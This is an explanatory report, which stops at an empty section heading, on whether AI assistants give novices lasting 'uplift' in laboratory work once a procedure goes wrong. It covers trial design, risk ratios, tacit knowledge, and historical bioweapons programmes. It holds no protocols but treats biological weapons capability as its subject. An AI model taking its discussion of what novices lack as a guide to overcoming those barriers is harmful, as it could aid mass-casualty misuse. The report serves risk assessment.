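# Whether AI help to novices holds up when a task stops following the written procedure

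## What uplift is, and what it means for a task to leave the script

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI assistant than comparable people do without one, usually with only the internet. The term is used mostly in AI safety, where the people are typically novices, with little or no hands-on experience of the task, and the task is a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, such as part of the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The worry is that a chatbot could enable someone to do work they could not do before. Its knowledge of biology, however extensive, is not much of a danger by itself, since libraries hold many of the same facts.

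Studies of uplift tend to use tasks with a known method. Real work goes wrong in ways the method does not cover, such as when the equipment is different, a step fails for no known reason, or the AI gives bad advice. An assistant that gets a beginner through the written steps may or may not help them handle these problems.

### Why developers and governments measure it

The main concern is how many people could do serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic explained in an earlier edition that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and that nothing suggested defences would improve to match. A separate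 threshold covers novel weapons, where the user is a well-funded team rather than a novice. Without AI help, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). The baseline is the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level and called the danger "novice uplift".

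Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. They object that most evaluations compare AI systems with one another and miss what happens when a person uses one. This is the argument for trials with human participants, which developers have helped fund. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the purpose of a laboratory trial with novices as mapping misuse risks and building safeguards.

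Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute applies the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used it, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over an earlier one. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it implies that AI helps, while a trial can find that people do worse with it.

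### How a trial measures uplift

In the standard design, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they care about and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms. One arm gets AI plus the internet and the other gets the internet alone. Both attempt the same task with the same time limit, and the researchers count how many people in each arm meet a success criterion set beforehand. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large enough difference in success is due to the AI.

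The control arm gets the internet so that the comparison shows what AI adds to what people already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a user beyond conventional tools. They propose adding a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer. That condition is hard to run for laboratory work because a person has to do the physical steps.

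What counts as "the internet alone" also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that search engines now build AI into their results, so a control group can get AI help without looking for it. That would make uplift look smaller than it would against the tools of 2021, the baseline OpenAI chose. Researchers can block the AI features, but then the control group is using a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use.

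Two numbers usually summarise the result. If 80% of people succeed with AI and 40% without it, the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 2, and the difference is 40 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it allows comparison across tasks scored in different ways.

Uplift ratios are unreliable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. They are right if the task is impossible without AI, but in a trial, one success among 50 people with AI and none among 50 without it also gives an infinite ratio, on almost no evidence. Small counts above zero still give very imprecise ratios. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and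 colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, in which four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it finished the core workflow. The ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Even large groups can miss rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable starting point for detecting successes that happen about 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of showing no successes.

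### Following steps and understanding them

A person can follow steps well without knowing why they work. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki based an account of expertise on that observation in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984) and a 1986 book chapter of the same title. Routine experts perform familiar procedures quickly, accurately and almost automatically. Adaptive experts also perform them efficiently, but can change a procedure or invent a new one when the familiar one does not fit.

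On their account, conceptual knowledge makes the difference. This is a mental model of the thing the procedure acts on, good enough to show what each step is for. Someone who knows what a step is for can tell which substitutes would do the same job. People show this understanding when they can explain why the procedure works, or at least can judge whether a variation on it is sound or adjust it when the constraints change. Someone without that knowledge can only make small adjustments and try things by trial and error once the usual version stops working.

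Their examples are mostly about plants. An amateur may repeatedly grow excellent African violets in a greenhouse that controls its own temperature and humidity, without ever learning what the flower needs or what is in the fertiliser. The results will stay excellent for as long as the greenhouse works. A farmer who has seen what odd weather and disease do to a crop can probably deal with the next bad year and advise the neighbours. Tests given only in a stable environment can't distinguish these two kinds of expert, because both do well there.

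The 1984 paper is more an argument than a test, and the later evidence is modest. *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) describes a small study in which business consultants handled hypothetical new problems in running a restaurant better than restaurant managers, who stayed closer to their own experience. In the paper's own data, on the scientists who directed NASA's Mars rovers in 2004, routine and adaptive expertise both grew over the mission, but neither significantly predicted the other. That result comes from one team, but it is evidence against inferring adaptive skill from routine performance.

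A novice with an AI assistant is neither kind of expert. The AI provides the steps, and any conceptual knowledge is in the model rather than the person. It is an open question whether the two together behave like a routine expert or an adaptive one.

Tacit knowledge is a separate idea, though the two are easy to confuse. It is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn through practice or from one another. Hong and colleagues give the examples of sterile technique and judging cell health by eye, both of which trainees have traditionally learned from a mentor. Tacit know-how can be entirely routine, like a steady hand, and the reason for a step can be easy to write down. A novice may therefore fail at a scripted task despite having the full script, and may need only one sentence of explanation to solve a problem the script doesn't cover.

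Hatano and Inagaki also noted that a recipe specifying onion chopped at dial 2 of a food processor produces a standard dish more reliably but gives the cook less chance to learn why each part of the recipe is there. "Deskilling" can refer to either effect. Scholars of weapons use it for technology that lowers the skill a task needs, which lets more people do it. In that sense, deskilling by AI is uplift. Researchers on automation use it for the loss of skill in a person who relies on a machine, which is a reason to expect trouble when the AI is wrong or missing. From here on, this report uses the word only in the automation sense.

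### Five ways to leave the script

A scripted task is one that a person can complete by following documented steps under the conditions those steps assume. Finding the steps may be part of the task. An off-script condition is one the steps do not cover, which aviation and spaceflight engineers call "off-nominal".

In *Training for Generalization* (2018), Billman, Catrambone and colleagues taught 27 engineering students to run procedures on simulated space station equipment. During training, the students were always told which procedure to use and never saw one fail. They were then tested on tasks that differed from the training by increasing amounts. One task was nearly identical to it. Another required the students to pick out and combine parts of procedures. In others, a procedure would fail unless the student first changed the state of the equipment, and in the last, the students had to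 write and run their own procedure. Success tended to fall as the tasks became less like the training. The groups were small and the researchers call the study exploratory, but it shows that leaving the script is a matter of degree and that an experimenter can set the degree.

Tasks also differ in how they leave the script. Five conditions need separate names, because an assistant could be good at one and useless at another. The example here is baking bread.

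| Condition | What happens | In the kitchen | Is the AI still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed local conditions | The steps are sound, but the materials, equipment or surroundings differ from what they assume | The oven runs hotter than its dial shows | Yes |
| Known failure | Something goes wrong, and a documented fix exists outside the steps | The dough does not rise, and the back of the book has a page on old yeast | Yes |
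| New failure | Something goes wrong, and no document gives the cause | The loaf collapses although everything seemed right | Yes |
| Wrong advice | The AI gives a false instruction or diagnosis | The assistant gives the baking time for a loaf half the size | Yes |
| Loss of the AI | The person has to carry on alone | The phone dies with the bread in the oven | No |

The last column matters because performance depends entirely on the novice's own skill only when the AI is lost. Taking the AI away therefore tests what the person has learned rather than whether AI help is robust. If the procedure breaks but the AI stays in place, the test measures what the person and the AI can do together, and someone who has learned nothing might still do well.

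The conditions can overlap. If an AI misdiagnoses a new failure, the novice has to deal with both the failure and wrong advice. The novice also usually does not know which condition applies. A flat loaf, for example, looks much the same whether the yeast was old, the kitchen was cold or the assistant got the quantities wrong.

Researchers have practical reasons to stay on the script. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that misuse studies have to narrow the routes open to participants to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. The same caution applies to good results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for reporting findings that names the population, task, comparison and period, and says that anything beyond that scope needs further evidence. A success rate on a scripted task,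 reported this way, does not cover what happens when the task departs from the script.

### What would count as collapse

Collapse means that uplift is clear on scripted tasks but small or absent in off-script conditions. Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the scale, as some invented numbers show. The last column gives roughly how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

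| Invented result | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted task | 80% | 40% | 2 | 40 points | 20 |
| Off script, version A | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 2 points | 3,800 |
| Off script, version B | 6% | 2% | 3 | 4 points | 370 |

Version A counts as collapse on either measure. In version B, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 while the gain falls from 40 points to 4. A reader who goes by the ratio will report that AI helps even more off the script, while one who goes by the gain will report that nine tenths of the help has disappeared.

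The difference in percentage points and the ratio are both correct, but they answer different questions. The difference gives the number of extra successes. For every 100 people who try, AI adds 40 successes on the scripted task and 4 on the off-script task. The ratio gives the factor by which AI multiplies the existing risk, and tripling the risk of a rare catastrophe matters. But the ratio's maximum depends on the control group's success rate. If 40% of the control group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because the success rate with AI cannot exceed 100%. If 2% succeed, the ratio could reach 50. Comparing ratios between an easy scripted task and a hard off-script one therefore biases the result against finding that AI's benefit collapses off script. Studies should report the raw success rates along with both measures.

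A fall in success rates does not by itself mean that uplift has collapsed. If the success rate fell from 80% to 40% with AI help and from 40% to 20% without it, both groups would succeed half as often, but the ratio between them would still be 2.

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, which is plenty to detect the scripted effect in the table but far too few to detect either of the off-script effects. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find clear uplift on the script and "no significant difference" off it without showing whether the uplift had collapsed. For this situation, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter.

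### Why recovery matters in long tasks

None of this would matter much if trouble were rare. In a long task it is not, even when every step is fairly reliable.

Take a task of 20 steps with a 5% chance of trouble at each, independent of the others, and suppose that any trouble left unfixed ends the attempt. The chance of meeting no trouble at all is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. That is the success rate of someone who carries out every written step perfectly and can fix nothing. If the person fixes a share $r$ of the troubles, the success rate becomes

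$$\left(1 - 0.05\,(1 - r)\right)^{20}$$

If novices fix half of all troubles, 60% of attempts succeed, and if they fix nine in ten, 90% do. An AI that helped a novice go from fixing half to fixing nine in ten would therefore raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, without improving how the novice carries out any written step. An AI that helped only with the written steps could not raise the success rate above 36%.

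This is an illustration, and real steps are not independent. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. A mistake can also show up several steps later, and one badly set instrument can spoil many steps at once. If problems cluster like this, more than 36% of attempts will have none, and the rest will have several.

People can also try again without working out what went wrong. The novices in that trial had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and three independent attempts at 36% each would give a 74% chance of at least one success. But retrying works only when failures are due to chance, not when they have a lasting cause, such as an oven that runs hot and burns every loaf.

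## The view that AI help fails when the procedure fails

Some researchers expect an AI assistant to be of little use to a novice once the written procedure stops fitting the situation. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, makes the fullest case for this in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that since the 1980s people have claimed one new technology after another would let the untrained make such weapons, and that AI is only the latest. In her view, programmes struggled less with access to technology than with building up know-how, fitting the parts of the work together, and adapting methods to their own equipment and staff.

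Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes a similar case from the laboratory bench, drawing on interviews with scientists. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Written instructions record only part of what their authors know.
2. The place where someone uses the instructions always differs from the place where the authors wrote them.
3. Adapting them to the new place takes judgement, which people acquire through practice.
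4. A novice lacks that judgement, and so cannot tell good AI advice from bad.

If all four claims hold, a novice who asks an AI for help gets more instructions but no better idea of how to use them. If conditions always differ from those in the original laboratory, nobody working elsewhere ever has a fully scripted task, so AI help should also disappoint on ordinary protocols when nothing has gone wrong.

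### What written instructions leave out

The idea that written instructions are incomplete predates chatbots. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small, and someone who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days. Collins interviewed people at all seven British laboratories he found that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

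Only people who had built the laser could pass on the skill. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn it from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. A chatbot is in much the same position, because it may have the details of a task but has never done it by hand.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the argument to nuclear weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and making one again would partly mean reinventing it. In *The Independent*, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb was too simple a job. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, many of them working on engineering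 problems that the physicists had expected to be easier.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley met the same overconfidence among former weapons scientists. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalled asking one whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He said that of course they could, and that it was easy. When she had him go through the work stage by stage, he kept thinking of other things they would have to know, and he eventually decided that it was not so simple.

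Instructions do leave things out, and whether an AI assistant can supply them depends on why they were left out. Spinardi and MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". An assistant can pass on something that people merely failed to mention, provided that someone wrote it down elsewhere, but not something that nobody can put into words.

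Much of what the laser builders lacked was information that nobody had mentioned to them. One laboratory received equations for the shape of a part and the impression that the shape had to be very exact, and it never managed to make the part. Another British laboratory filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the first laboratory's loss at perhaps six months and £2,000, and one sentence would have prevented it. Rivalry kept some of this information out of print. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins warned that the field probably suited his thesis unusually well because it was new and experimental.

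In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story that involves both kinds of knowledge. For years, Western scientists could not match Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, and some thought the Soviets had made them up. After the Cold War, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the trick of greasing a thread with oil from one's own skin instead of animal fat. That trick is easy to write down, but the British scientists still needed about a year of practice before they could get the same results.

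### A plant that had the documents

Her main historical case is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. A Russian institute had designed a biological weapon and sent samples to the plant with documentation that, according to the interview, ran to about 400 pages. The plant's staff tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. Scientists from the institute then joined them, and they succeeded after three more years. The weapon they produced was different from the original.

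The two periods are evidence for different steps of the argument. The first two years suggest that the documents left out something the staff needed. During the other three, the designers, who knew most about the weapon, were in the building and still had to find out by experiment what would work there. This is good evidence that working at a new site can require a great deal of adaptation, but weaker evidence that judgement was what was lacking, because the designers presumably had plenty of it and still needed three years. An AI that knew everything the designers knew might have saved the first two years but not much of the other three.

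Most of what those designers knew would not be in an AI's training data, because it never left a secret programme. By contrast, thousands of people use ordinary laboratory techniques and complain about them online. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that when scientists ask one another about a commercial kit that isn't working, a fix that worked in one laboratory often fails in another.

She also describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after he went home. The suspected cause was some local difference, perhaps in the water. He failed even though he had received the hands-on teaching that a novice with a chatbot lacks. This supports the claim that sites differ, but it also suggests that a skilled person's judgement may not be enough to cope with the difference.

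In these cases, people worked from documents, sometimes with visits from experts, but none had an AI assistant to answer their questions. They are like the control group in an uplift trial, so the cases don't show how they would have done with AI. The closest thing to AI help was the designers' visit to Stepnogorsk, which helped, but slowly.

### Secrecy and bad management

Weapons programmes may have done badly for other reasons. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), four scholars review Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on the subject. One reviewer, Jacques Hymans, notes that she describes the Soviet programme as organised in completely the wrong way for using knowledge, and asks how it then achieved anything at all. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thinks a programme with so many problems is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce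 new weapons. The same doubt applies to tacit knowledge, since a badly run plant might take five years to do what a well-run one could do in two.

She replied that no single factor explains the outcomes. Political interference, secrecy, fragmented teams and missing expertise made one another worse, and freedom from interference did not guarantee success either. South Africa's programme had that freedom, and its director used it for personal gain. This is a reasonable account of the history. But if the causes worked only in combination, we cannot tell from these cases how much difference the missing expertise made by itself, and we would need to know that to predict the effect of AI.

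Secrecy is also part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own theory. *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) argues that covert programmes suffer more because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. In the interview she explains that a scientist who is stuck may not know which colleague could help, or even who else is in the programme. This looks like the part of the problem that AI would change most, because someone who dares not ask a colleague can ask a chatbot, unless its safeguards block the request. So the more of the historical difficulty one attributes to secrecy, the less reassuring the history is about AI.

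Hymans also complained that the book never clearly says what counts as success. In reply, she pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties. She had therefore left out a 1984 attack in Oregon by followers of the guru Rajneesh, because it was crude and local. The definition suits a study of state programmes, but it means that the failures she describes were failures at something very ambitious. They are little evidence of how often untrained people manage something smaller.

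The two writers both discuss Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons, but they describe it differently. Olvera says that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists, who lacked experience of the particular steps. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the people involved had practically no relevant training in biology. The case is about tacit knowledge if Olvera is right, but if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the cult may have lacked textbook knowledge, which a chatbot is good at providing.

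### Knowledge that no one person has

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that people who expect AI to overcome the tacit knowledge barrier see tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down with a bit more effort. She distinguishes three places where this knowledge is found.

Personal knowledge is the skill that an individual builds over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so people do something essential without knowing it, and others pick it up by working next to them for a long time. A team creates communal knowledge together, and no member has all of it, so it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's habits and the way it arranges work, which can help people learn from one another or stop them. She argues that repeating past work, or adapting it to a new purpose, takes all three.

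After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take their skills to Iran or North Korea. She says in the interview that this was her instinct too. She later came to think it was a mistake at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, because keeping a team together on familiar work preserved the knowledge that made the team dangerous.

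Novices working alone with a chatbot have no team or institution, but it is less clear how much that matters for the tasks in uplift studies. She writes about whole weapons programmes, and criticises other analysts for looking only at the earliest stage of one. In a whole programme, different specialists have to combine their work, so lacking a team is a serious handicap. Novices attempting one laboratory procedure over a few weeks mostly need personal skill. Her argument therefore applies more to programmes than to single procedures, and a trial in which novices did well at one procedure would not refute it.

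### Can a novice judge the advice?

In the last part of the argument, which is the most directly about AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, trades that people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Each step of the work involves dozens of small judgements. An experienced worker notices that something looks slightly wrong, or remembers that a particular machine works poorly in hot weather. A person in an improvised laboratory would see the work fail and might not understand why for weeks, if ever.

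A reader who has worked with DNA commented under the essay that this is somewhat exaggerated, and that basic coordination and first-year college knowledge are enough for most of the work she describes. Neither she nor the commenter offers data. They disagree about how often a step needs expert judgment, which probably varies a lot between procedures.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries that AI advice can contain critical errors that only an expert would catch. In the January 2024 interview (George Mason University, 2024), she describes a nuclear weapons specialist who asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer was plausible but partly invented, including testimony before Congress that he never gave. He could tell because he was the subject. The example is old by AI standards, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but her point depends on whether the user can recognise the ones that remain.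 Because this is a question about human behaviour, researchers can answer it with experiments, but not from the history of weapons programmes.

She adds that new tools cause new problems, and that a novice cannot tell whether a failure comes from the tool or from their own work. Even experts have to check what they receive. When the spy Klaus Fuchs passed the Soviet Union information about the American atomic bomb, Soviet physicists hoped it would spare them a lot of work, but they ended up redoing the calculations and laboratory work themselves.

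An AI can help with troubleshooting, but she argues that its advice is still only explicit information. In her view, even error-free advice does not give the user laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust for local conditions.

This view is partly true by definition. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey for RAND, argues that analysts should stop presuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains in a summary of the paper that tacit knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words. Anything a chatbot writes is therefore explicit, however useful it is. But explicit information can be written in advance or in response to a problem. The documents sent to Stepnogorsk were written in advance by people whose own plant worked differently. An assistant can respond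 to a description or photograph of what has just gone wrong, and can ask what else the user sees. Collins's laser builders got some of their help over the telephone, which also carries only words, but they were trained physicists talking to people who had built the laser.

Her reply still holds on one point, that a novice has to notice something is wrong and report the detail that matters to get useful advice. A novice who sees nothing odd has no reason to ask. Many of Olvera's examples are of people who failed to notice the problem or report the right detail.

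A camera might get round this, but the two writers disagree. When the interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a device that could look at a dish of cells and tell the user whether they were healthy, she doubted a machine could hold that sort of skill and said a human would always be needed somewhere. Olvera says none of the difficulties is permanent. AI can give feedback on laboratory technique from live video, and even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise transferable eventually. Olvera's position is easier to defend, but it implies that the difficulties will end at some point, so evaluators would have to keep checking whether they have. She thinks most evaluators are not equipped to do this, because they test textbook knowledge. She names the virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio as one of a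 handful of exceptions, and considers it an open question whether even those capture enough practical skill.

The argument also assumes that the novice must supply the judgement. The AI could supply it instead, if it is usually right. A novice can also test advice without understanding it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says in the interview that the way to find out whether something is feasible is to try to make it.

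How well this works depends on how long each attempt takes. Suppose a failure has five possible causes and the novice can test only one at a time. If each test takes a day, the novice can test all five within a week, and the order in which the AI lists them hardly matters. If each test takes three weeks, the novice can test only two in the eight weeks that Hong and colleagues gave their participants. A novice who picked at random would then have a 40% chance of testing the right one, so success depends heavily on a person or the AI knowing which causes to test first.

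Results can also be misleading. Scientists have told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they sometimes repeat a procedure in what seems the same way, fail again and again, and then succeed without knowing why. In such work, a single result does not show whether the advice was right. A novice might drop a correct diagnosis after one unlucky try, or spend the remaining weeks on a wrong one. Her argument is strongest for slow, unreliable procedures like these, and much weaker where a mistake shows up within the hour and the novice can ask again.

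## The view that AI can supply the missing judgement

The opposite view is that novices need less judgement than the sceptics think, and that an AI can provide what they do need. The fullest case for the first claim comes from SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the virology test that Olvera mentions. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no document describes. Some of these skills take days to learn and others take years, so treating them as a single barrier makes them all look as hard as the hardest one.

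They focus less on why a skill is hard to put into words than on how long it takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it. They also cover only non-experts carrying out laboratory protocols, so they leave much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case about teams and institutions unaddressed.

### From steady hands to expert judgement

SecureBio's scientists rank laboratory skills from easiest to hardest. The last column of this table, which is not from SecureBio, gives the off-script condition, if any, that each skill helps with.

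| Skill | What it involves | Estimated time to learn | Off-script condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | Handling tools and samples cleanly and accurately | Days with supervision, weeks without | None |
| Running a workflow | Doing every step, in order and on time | Weeks to months | None |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months | Known failure |
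| Adjusting a procedure | Allowing for different equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years | Changed local conditions |
| Diagnosing new failures | Finding the cause of a failure that no document covers | Years | New failure |

The times are estimates from experience, not measurements. Only the estimate for manual technique gives separate times for people with a supervisor (days) and people without one (weeks). If supervision speeds up the other skills as much, someone working alone could need a year or more to learn those marked "weeks to months".

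A sceptic could accept most of this table. Jia and colleagues say that expert judgement is a legitimate barrier for novices, and that developing it often takes years of practice and access to mentors. They argue that an untrained person may seldom need to cope with a procedure that has stopped fitting, not that such a person can.

They make two separate claims in support. The first is that the simplest routes to harm mostly require the easier skills. Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, quotes their estimate that people can learn many of the relevant skills in days and become competent within a few weeks. This is hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' trial, in which very few novices finished the core workflow, although someone can be competent at each technique and still fail to complete the whole sequence. The scientists add that basic skills do not immediately equip anyone to develop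 a weapon.

The other claim is that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, so imperfect technique can still give a usable result. If half the problems in the earlier 20-step example were harmless, a person who couldn't fix any of them would succeed 60% of the time instead of 36%.

Procedures tolerate some mistakes much better than others, though. A slightly inaccurate measurement may only reduce the yield, while using the wrong material produces nothing, even with perfect technique. Some procedures are also far less forgiving than others. The claim is therefore more convincing for people who can choose an easy task than for those who have to complete a particular one.

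### Students, amateurs and people working alone

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. Amateurs use community laboratories or build their own, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

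This is good evidence that basic skills are common, but much weaker evidence that people can handle problems alone, because most of these people learned in places where someone else could help. A student usually works through an exercise that the teacher has already got working in the same room with the same equipment. When it fails, somebody nearby can often explain why. This resembles the apprenticeship Olvera describes. The amateurs at home are closer to the novice in an uplift study, but the accounts of their successes don't include how many people tried and gave up.

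The objection does little to weaken the claim about basic skills, since ordinary courses teach them and supervision is easy to find. But it undermines any inference that because students succeed with a teacher, novices can rescue a failing experiment without one.

In their RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey discuss a well-known case of someone who managed without a teacher, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use his case, along with past efforts to document work on viruses, to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can describe those elements in words. But this is a single case from chemistry, and they know about it because he succeeded. He also did it years before chatbots existed, so the case shows that some determined people can succeed without AI, which is worrying but isn't evidence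 that AI provides uplift.

SecureBio's scientists go further and say that, historically, a lack of laboratory skill was not what held back novices who attempted biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. They disagree partly over words, because she uses "tacit knowledge" to cover more than laboratory skill. Both could be right if the attempts failed for lack of something other than laboratory skill.

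### Borrowed judgement

The easier a laboratory skill is to learn, the less uplift AI can provide, because people in the internet-only arm of a trial could learn it too. SecureBio's essay therefore makes novices look more capable, but it doesn't show that AI is the reason. To provide durable uplift, AI has to help with the harder skills in the table.

Jia and colleagues left that question for a later post on how AI is changing the barriers. Nine days after they published, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a study by SecureBio and RAND of the conversations in Hong and colleagues' trial. Rodriguez and colleagues think that novices who get repeated feedback from an AI could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a threat. But they were explaining the results of one trial, and did not present their post as the general account that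 Jia and colleagues had promised.

The argument appeared earlier in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and AI assistants may have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of adjustments that people could put into words but seldom write down, and "communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields. According to the paper, AI should lower both of these barriers, since an assistant can tailor its instructions and draw on many disciplines at once.

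This and SecureBio's table make a much stronger case together than either does alone. The skill that AI cannot pass on is mostly manual, and a novice can learn it in days or weeks. Diagnosis takes years to learn, but people can convey much of it in words, so the AI can do it for the novice. The novice would then never need to become an adaptive expert.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the clearest account of how this might work. He worries less about fixed knowledge than about an AI that leads a person of average ability through a process that "might otherwise go wrong or require debugging". He compares this to technical support for someone who cannot fix a computer, except that the help would last for weeks or months.

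A convenient name for this is borrowed judgement: the AI makes the diagnosis, and the person acts on it without needing to understand it. The person still has to do three things:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. describe it, or show it, well enough for the AI to work out the cause;
3. carry out the fix.

Technical support is an encouraging precedent because people fix their computers every day without learning what was wrong. But it is an easy case, because a computer often displays an error message, most fixes take minutes, and a failed fix seldom destroys the machine. A failing experiment may show no sign of trouble for days, and by then the sample may be ruined.

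Some advocates treat access to judgement as equivalent to having it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that, since leading models had outscored most virologists on a troubleshooting test, expert skill could spread from a few hundred people to hundreds of millions. That follows only if a person who can consult an expert is roughly as capable as the expert. The article concedes that freely available models could not yet create and release a virus on behalf of a user with no expertise. Models have improved a great deal since then, but improved answers alone do not teach users what to ask.

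Brent and McKelvey's study has the same gap. They held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance on a laboratory task with a virus to be accurate. This is evidence that models can put a lot of supposedly tacit knowledge into words, but it does not show whether a novice would have asked the same questions or managed to act on the answers.

*opus made a biodevice w me*, a LessWrong post, is a first-person account of borrowed judgement by someone with very little experience who designed a biotech device with AI. Hardware problems used to leave the writer stuck, but this time they kept going until the device worked. One success is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that AI may help people persist as well as diagnose problems. That matters because Amodei counts impatience as a possible protection, since most disturbed individuals may not have the patience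 for months of work, even with an AI guiding them.

### What the borrower still has to do

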